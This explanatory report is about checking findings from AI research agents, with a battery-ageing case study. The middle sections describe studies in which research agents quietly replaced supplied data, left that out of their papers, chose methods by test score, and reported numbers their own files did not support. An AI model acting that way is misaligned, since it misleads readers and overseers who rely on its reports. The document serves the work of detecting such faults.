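If the hospital has many weak leads and fresh data will arrive anyway, it can instead screen its 500 hypotheses at the 0.05 level, accept that a third of the findings will be false, and retest those findings once on later stays. In the example, this kept 32 of the 50 true effects, compared with 19 for a strict correction on the original table. The agent must not try again on the same stays after seeing the retest results.

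When the hospital is testing a single strong claim, such as "the infusion shortens stays by a day", the number of hypotheses matters less than the choice among 32 defensible ways to test it. The hospital could use Agentic Bootstrap to check whether its preferred analysis gives an unusual answer, then preregister that analysis and run it once on the next three months of stays.

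## How is a single surprising finding confirmed?

Statistical corrections shorten a list of findings, but a finding that passes them can still come from a miscopied number, a change in a sensor or a confounder (something that affects both things the finding connects). Confirming one finding therefore takes several different checks.

AutoDiscovery gave a group of students in the University of Washington class a lead that makes a good test case. Their data on lithium-ion cells suggested that diagnostic tests of a cell's health may speed up its ageing. Such a test usually charges and discharges the cell fully to measure its capacity, the amount of charge it can hold. Ai2 reports that the lead rested on a correlation and that confirming it would take a controlled experiment. Ai2 describes no further checks, so the battery checks below are proposals, some of which draw on published battery research.

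| Step | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the code and match every number to its output | Invented, miscopied and misattributed numbers | Correct calculations on bad data |
| 2. Look for faults in the data | Recording changes, duplicates, leakage | Real patterns with a different cause |
| 3. List rival explanations and run the test most likely to sink the claim | The rivals on the list | Rivals that nobody thought of |
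| 4. Test the claim on data from another source | Quirks of one laboratory or dataset | Confounders that both sources share |
| 5. Change the suspected cause | Confounders, including unknown ones | Differences between the experiment and ordinary use |
| 6. Search the literature and ask specialists | Mistaken claims that the finding is new | Unpublished work that the specialists haven't heard of |

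### Does the number belong to the right result?

The checker first reruns the code from the raw data in an empty folder, so that files left over from earlier attempts can't supply the results. The checker then traces each number in the report to its source in the output. If the battery report says that frequently tested cells lost 12% of their capacity, the output should show that figure as the average for those cells at the stated age.

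Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that agents often get the second part wrong. They checked 256 numbers by hand in papers that agents had written for Lee and colleagues' unsolved research problems. The agents' files did not support 53 of them. Of these 53, 47 appeared in the files but described something else, such as a different experiment or a standard deviation instead of an average. One paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

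Searching the result files for each value is therefore a poor check. It accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two parts of the sample. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. The program then changes the number's last digits to create up to ten false values, and certifies the original only if it fits the context better than every false value.

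Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. But the program certified only about 23% of all the numbers. Uncertified numbers need a closer look, though most of them also turned out to be correct.

Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the supported numbers, compared with 49% for the program. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted seven. The two work best together, and in the part of the sample that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were sound.

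### What a finished paper leaves out

Readers often have the final paper but not the code and traces. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much this matters for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The researchers had invented the task, so the models could not have seen the answers in training.

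In one experiment, researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest something was wrong. The AI Scientist v2 scored above these levels in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, without looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention that the data had changed. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

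A May 2026 *Science* news story about the study, excerpted by Library Learning Space (2026), described the systems as making up data and p-hacking. "Making up data" is fair in that a reader would believe the results came from the supplied dataset. But in one run, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping, which sounds more like an undisclosed shortcut than an attempt to deceive.

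The p-hacking came from how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose it 1% of the time before and 10% after. Selecting a method by its test score makes the method look better than it is.

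The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of breach: a poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selection by test score. For each kind, it reviewed 200 projects, half of which contained the breach.

| What the auditor received | Breaches caught | False alarms on clean projects |
|---|---|---|
| The finished paper | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, traces and code | 78% | 30% |

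When the auditor had only the paper, it flagged clean projects almost as often as flawed ones, so its verdict was barely better than a guess. Adding the traces and code helped a lot, but false alarms would still be a problem in practice. If ten of 100 projects contained a breach, the auditor would flag about eight of them along with 27 clean ones.

The researchers also inserted some breaches by hand and edited the traces to match, which may have made those breaches easier to find. A newer model would probably do better with the traces. Even an excellent reviewer who has only the paper may have no way to know that the data were replaced.

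### Faults in the battery data

Rerunning the code repeats any error in the data, so somebody also has to find out how the laboratory recorded the data and whether it changed its equipment, the temperature or the test partway through. Zhang, Niu and Xia (2026), in *Effects of Temperature and Mechanical Load on Li-Ion Battery Aging*, report that fast diagnostic tests at 25 °C showed an apparent recovery of capacity. If a laboratory switched between slow and fast tests, the measured capacity could change for reasons largely unrelated to wear.

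One cell's records can be duplicated under two file names. A less obvious problem is that a log can leave out cycles. Suppose two cells each lose 10% of their capacity after 550 full cycles, of which 50 were diagnostic for the first cell and five for the second. If the log counts only ordinary cycles, the first cell seems to have lost its 10% in 500 cycles and the second in 545. The frequently tested cell appears to wear about 9% faster, although both wore at the same rate.

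Leakage occurs when a variable meant to explain an outcome contains information about that outcome. The total number of tests in a cell's life has this problem, because a cell that lasts longer has time for more tests. A safer analysis would count the tests in the first 100 cycles and check whether that number predicts wear after cycle 100.

### The test most likely to sink the claim

For the battery lead, the most serious rival explanations come from the way laboratories schedule their tests.

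**Harsh conditions.** *Promise and Challenges of a Data-Driven Approach for Battery Lifetime Prognostics* (2020) describes 12 cells aged under conditions from gentle use at room temperature to fast charging and discharging in the heat. The researchers timed each diagnostic test to an expected loss of 5% of capacity. A cell in harsh conditions should lose 5% sooner, so it would have more tests in the same number of cycles. Here is what that could do to 80 invented cells if the tests did no damage at all:

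| | Tested often | Tested rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle conditions | 10 cells, 5% loss | 30 cells, 5% loss |
| Harsh conditions | 30 cells, 15% loss | 10 cells, 15% loss |
| Average | 12.5% loss | 7.5% loss |

The frequently tested cells lose five percentage points more on average, only because more of them were in harsh conditions.

**Reverse causation.** In *Accelerated lithium-ion battery cycle lifetime testing by condition-based reference performance tests* (2024), Wikner and Lesser schedule tests according to the cell's own capacity. Under such a schedule, rapid wear could cause frequent tests, rather than frequent tests causing rapid wear. The dates would help tell the two apart, because damage from testing should come after the extra tests.

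The laboratory in *One law to rule them all* (2019) tested its cells at least every 100 full cycles, or every two weeks if they were in storage. The number of tests therefore rises with use and time, both of which wear out a cell even without testing.

Under that last schedule, one diagnostic cycle per 100 adds 1% to a cell's use, so the cell should wear only about 1% faster if a diagnostic cycle does the same damage as an ordinary one. A much larger gap in wear between frequently and rarely tested cells would require either an unusually damaging test or a confounder.

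The best next check is to compare cells that had the same temperature, current, age and number of cycles but different numbers of tests. This needs no new measurements, and if the gap disappears, the claim loses its main support. But if the laboratory set its testing schedule entirely by the ageing conditions, no such cells exist, and further analysis of those data can't show whether the claim is right.

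### Should agents try to break their own findings?

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to spend most of their effort on attacks like this one. They contrast data analysis with programming, where an agent can run its code against tests and each failure eliminates a wrong program. An agent that keeps reanalysing the same dataset gets no such correction. It can change which data it excludes or which model it uses, but this mostly produces more explanations that fit. Eliminating explanations requires new measurements for which they predict different results.

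Fa and Culjak conclude that people should treat an agent's finding in an empirical science as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it, and that any observational claim should come with the best available attempt to refute it. Scientists had a reasonable excuse for skipping such attempts when they took a lot of time, but agents can make them in very little. Journals could require a runnable copy of each analysis, and reviewers could have their own agents try to refute its main claim.

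Their demonstration is weaker than their argument. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first agent reported a change of −0.045 points on a 27-point scale for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported a change of +0.0005 points for every 1 nmol/L, rather than 10, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060.

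On the first agent's scale, the second interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. So the two verdicts conflict, but the estimates are compatible, and both are tiny. The researchers also prompted the second agent to ignore the survey's design and adjust for very little, so they made some of the decisive choices themselves. The ten-round experiment with opposing beliefs is better evidence for their concern.

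Some fields can't do experiments. Nobody can rerun an ice age or assign countries to recessions, and much of geology and astronomy would never reach a conclusion if that required an experiment. Those fields need a different standard, such as predicting an observation nobody has made yet and then looking for it. They can also use natural experiments, as the SOD2 analysis did with inherited genetic variants.

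Fa and Culjak partly answer this objection, since attempts at refutation don't require a laboratory, but they would still call a claim that survives those attempts a hypothesis. That standard seems too strict for the hospital's midnight error, which a phone call to the records office could confirm. It suits the battery lead much better, because a laboratory can change how often it tests a cell.

An attack on a finding also has to be specific. Balani and Panda found that a general instruction to be harsh can make a model doubt real effects. It is more useful to ask the agent for a rival explanation, a test and the result each explanation predicts before it runs the test.

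### A different dataset, then an experiment

Held-out data from the students' own dataset would guard against a chance finding, but those cells probably followed the same test schedule. An unremarkable m-value wouldn't rule out the schedule as the cause either, because every defensible analysis could share the same confounder. Confirming the claim requires data from a laboratory that tested similar cells at different rates.

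Even a large dataset may not help confirm a finding. In the *Comprehensive battery aging dataset*, all 228 cells had a second check-up one week after the first and another every three weeks after that. Cells of the same age therefore had the same number of check-ups, so the effect of the check-ups can't be separated from the effect of age.

*A multi-stage lithium-ion battery aging dataset using various experimental design methodologies* is more promising because it includes stored cells with and without periodic diagnostic tests. Stored cells don't go through ordinary cycles, so damage from the tests should be easier to see. If tested and untested cells lost the same amount of capacity under the same storage conditions, that would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for storage.

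The claim is causal, so the strongest check is to change the testing and leave everything else alone. A laboratory could take 51 cells from one production batch and assign 17 at random to each of three groups:

- **Tested:** a diagnostic test every 50 cycles.
- **Paused:** the same rest at room temperature every 50 cycles, with an ordinary cycle instead of the diagnostic one.
- **Uninterrupted:** the same total number of cycles without pauses.

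The paused group matters because a test does more than charge and discharge a cell. In *Promise and Challenges*, for example, the researchers brought each cell to 25 °C and let it rest for three hours before testing it. All three groups would have the same diagnostic test at the start and after 1,000 cycles.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Tested cells lose clearly more capacity than both other groups | The tests cause extra wear |
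| Tested and paused cells lose the same, and more than uninterrupted cells | The pauses cause the extra wear |
| Tested cells lose no more than the others, to within one percentage point | The tests do no damage of that size |

The last result would refute the claim that testing every 50 cycles does substantial damage to these cells. For that, the 95% interval for the extra loss in the tested group would have to lie entirely below one percentage point. A p-value above 0.05 would not be enough, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. If similar cells typically vary by about one point, 17 cells per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The ageing tests in *One law to rule them all* typically took six months, so this experiment could take about as long.

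### Has somebody already found it?

Battery specialists were already taking seriously the possibility that the students' data raised. They call these diagnostics "reference performance tests", and a search for that term turns up *Effects of Reference Performance Testing during Aging Using Commercial Lithium-Ion Cells* (2006). The title matches the students' question almost exactly, so the paper is worth reading before planning the experiment. The multi-stage dataset's designers also varied the scope of their tests to limit their effect on the cells. The students' lead could still add something if it holds for newer cells or points to a larger effect.

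A novelty check therefore has to use the field's own vocabulary, and a specialist can often supply the right term in a minute. The check should cover methods sections and datasets as well as main results, because laboratories may routinely guard against an effect that is new to an agent. It should also include studies that tested the idea and found nothing.

A literature search can't find unpublished work, as the dispute over Claude's enzyme system showed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes another case of this, with its agent Co-Scientist. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not published the answer. Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem, and within two days it returned five explanations, with his team's at the top. Anyone relying on a literature search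 would have thought that hypothesis was new, but Penadés knew his team had already reached it.

### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

AI reviewers can review work much faster than agents produce it. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the agents spent 1,943 hours producing 135 papers, and an AI judge graded them in 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each. But a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if it relies on the agent's records, as happened with Claude Fable 5's faulty completion checker.

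Reviewing a finding with a different model may give a different result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had judged. Claude passed 12 on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six, and they agreed on only 22 of the 30. Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so repeating one judge's review would not have revealed the disagreement. The two judges also ran in different software, which may explain some of the disagreement.

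Both judges, including Anthropic's Claude, found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, so there was no sign that each judge simply favoured its own company's models. Thirty papers are too few to rule out a smaller bias.

AI reviewers seem most dependable when they can run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a twelve-week project in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work, and they checked it reliably when they ran the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing it. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models, so reviewers could check the results by computer, which isn't possible for a finding that depends on six months of battery wear.

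### More leads than anyone can test

Language models can help with the code, the data and the literature, but an experiment takes people, equipment and time. Google DeepMind, which benefits if scientists use its agents, argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate while testing them remains slow and expensive. Even in an automated laboratory, cells take time to grow. The company pays some independent researchers to test agents' hypotheses in the laboratory, and it wants governments to fund more shared facilities. Zitnik and colleagues would have scientists choose the experiments and AI keep the record that links each result to its hypothesis.

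The order of the checks can save a lot of this time. If a lead has to pass several independent checks, the cheapest plan on average is to start with the check that has the highest chance of ending the investigation per hour of work. Here are some invented figures for a battery lead that is worth pursuing only if it is both true and new:

| Check | Hours of work | Chance that it ends the investigation | Chance per hour |
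|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| Search for data faults | 8 | 40% | 5% |
| Controlled experiment | 400 | 50% | 0.125% |

Checking a lead in this order takes an average of 2 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 400, or about 176 hours. The reverse order takes about 405 hours. In practice, the literature search should often come first. It is last in the list of steps because it provides the least evidence about whether a claim is true.

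A laboratory can choose between leads with a similar calculation, multiplying the chance that a lead is true by its value if true, then dividing by the cost of testing it. Bayesian surprise is a poor substitute because surprising results are more likely to be false and may have no use. The chance and the value are guesses, and a specialist may guess differently from an agent.

There is a little evidence that agents can help with the choice. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks by chance 30% of the time.

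At least in Google DeepMind's account, nobody tested the drugs that both of them had passed over, so the comparison can't show how many good candidates they missed. A laboratory could test its eight top-ranked leads along with two drawn at random from the rest. If the random leads succeeded as often as the top-ranked ones over several rounds, the laboratory would know that its ranking was not helping.
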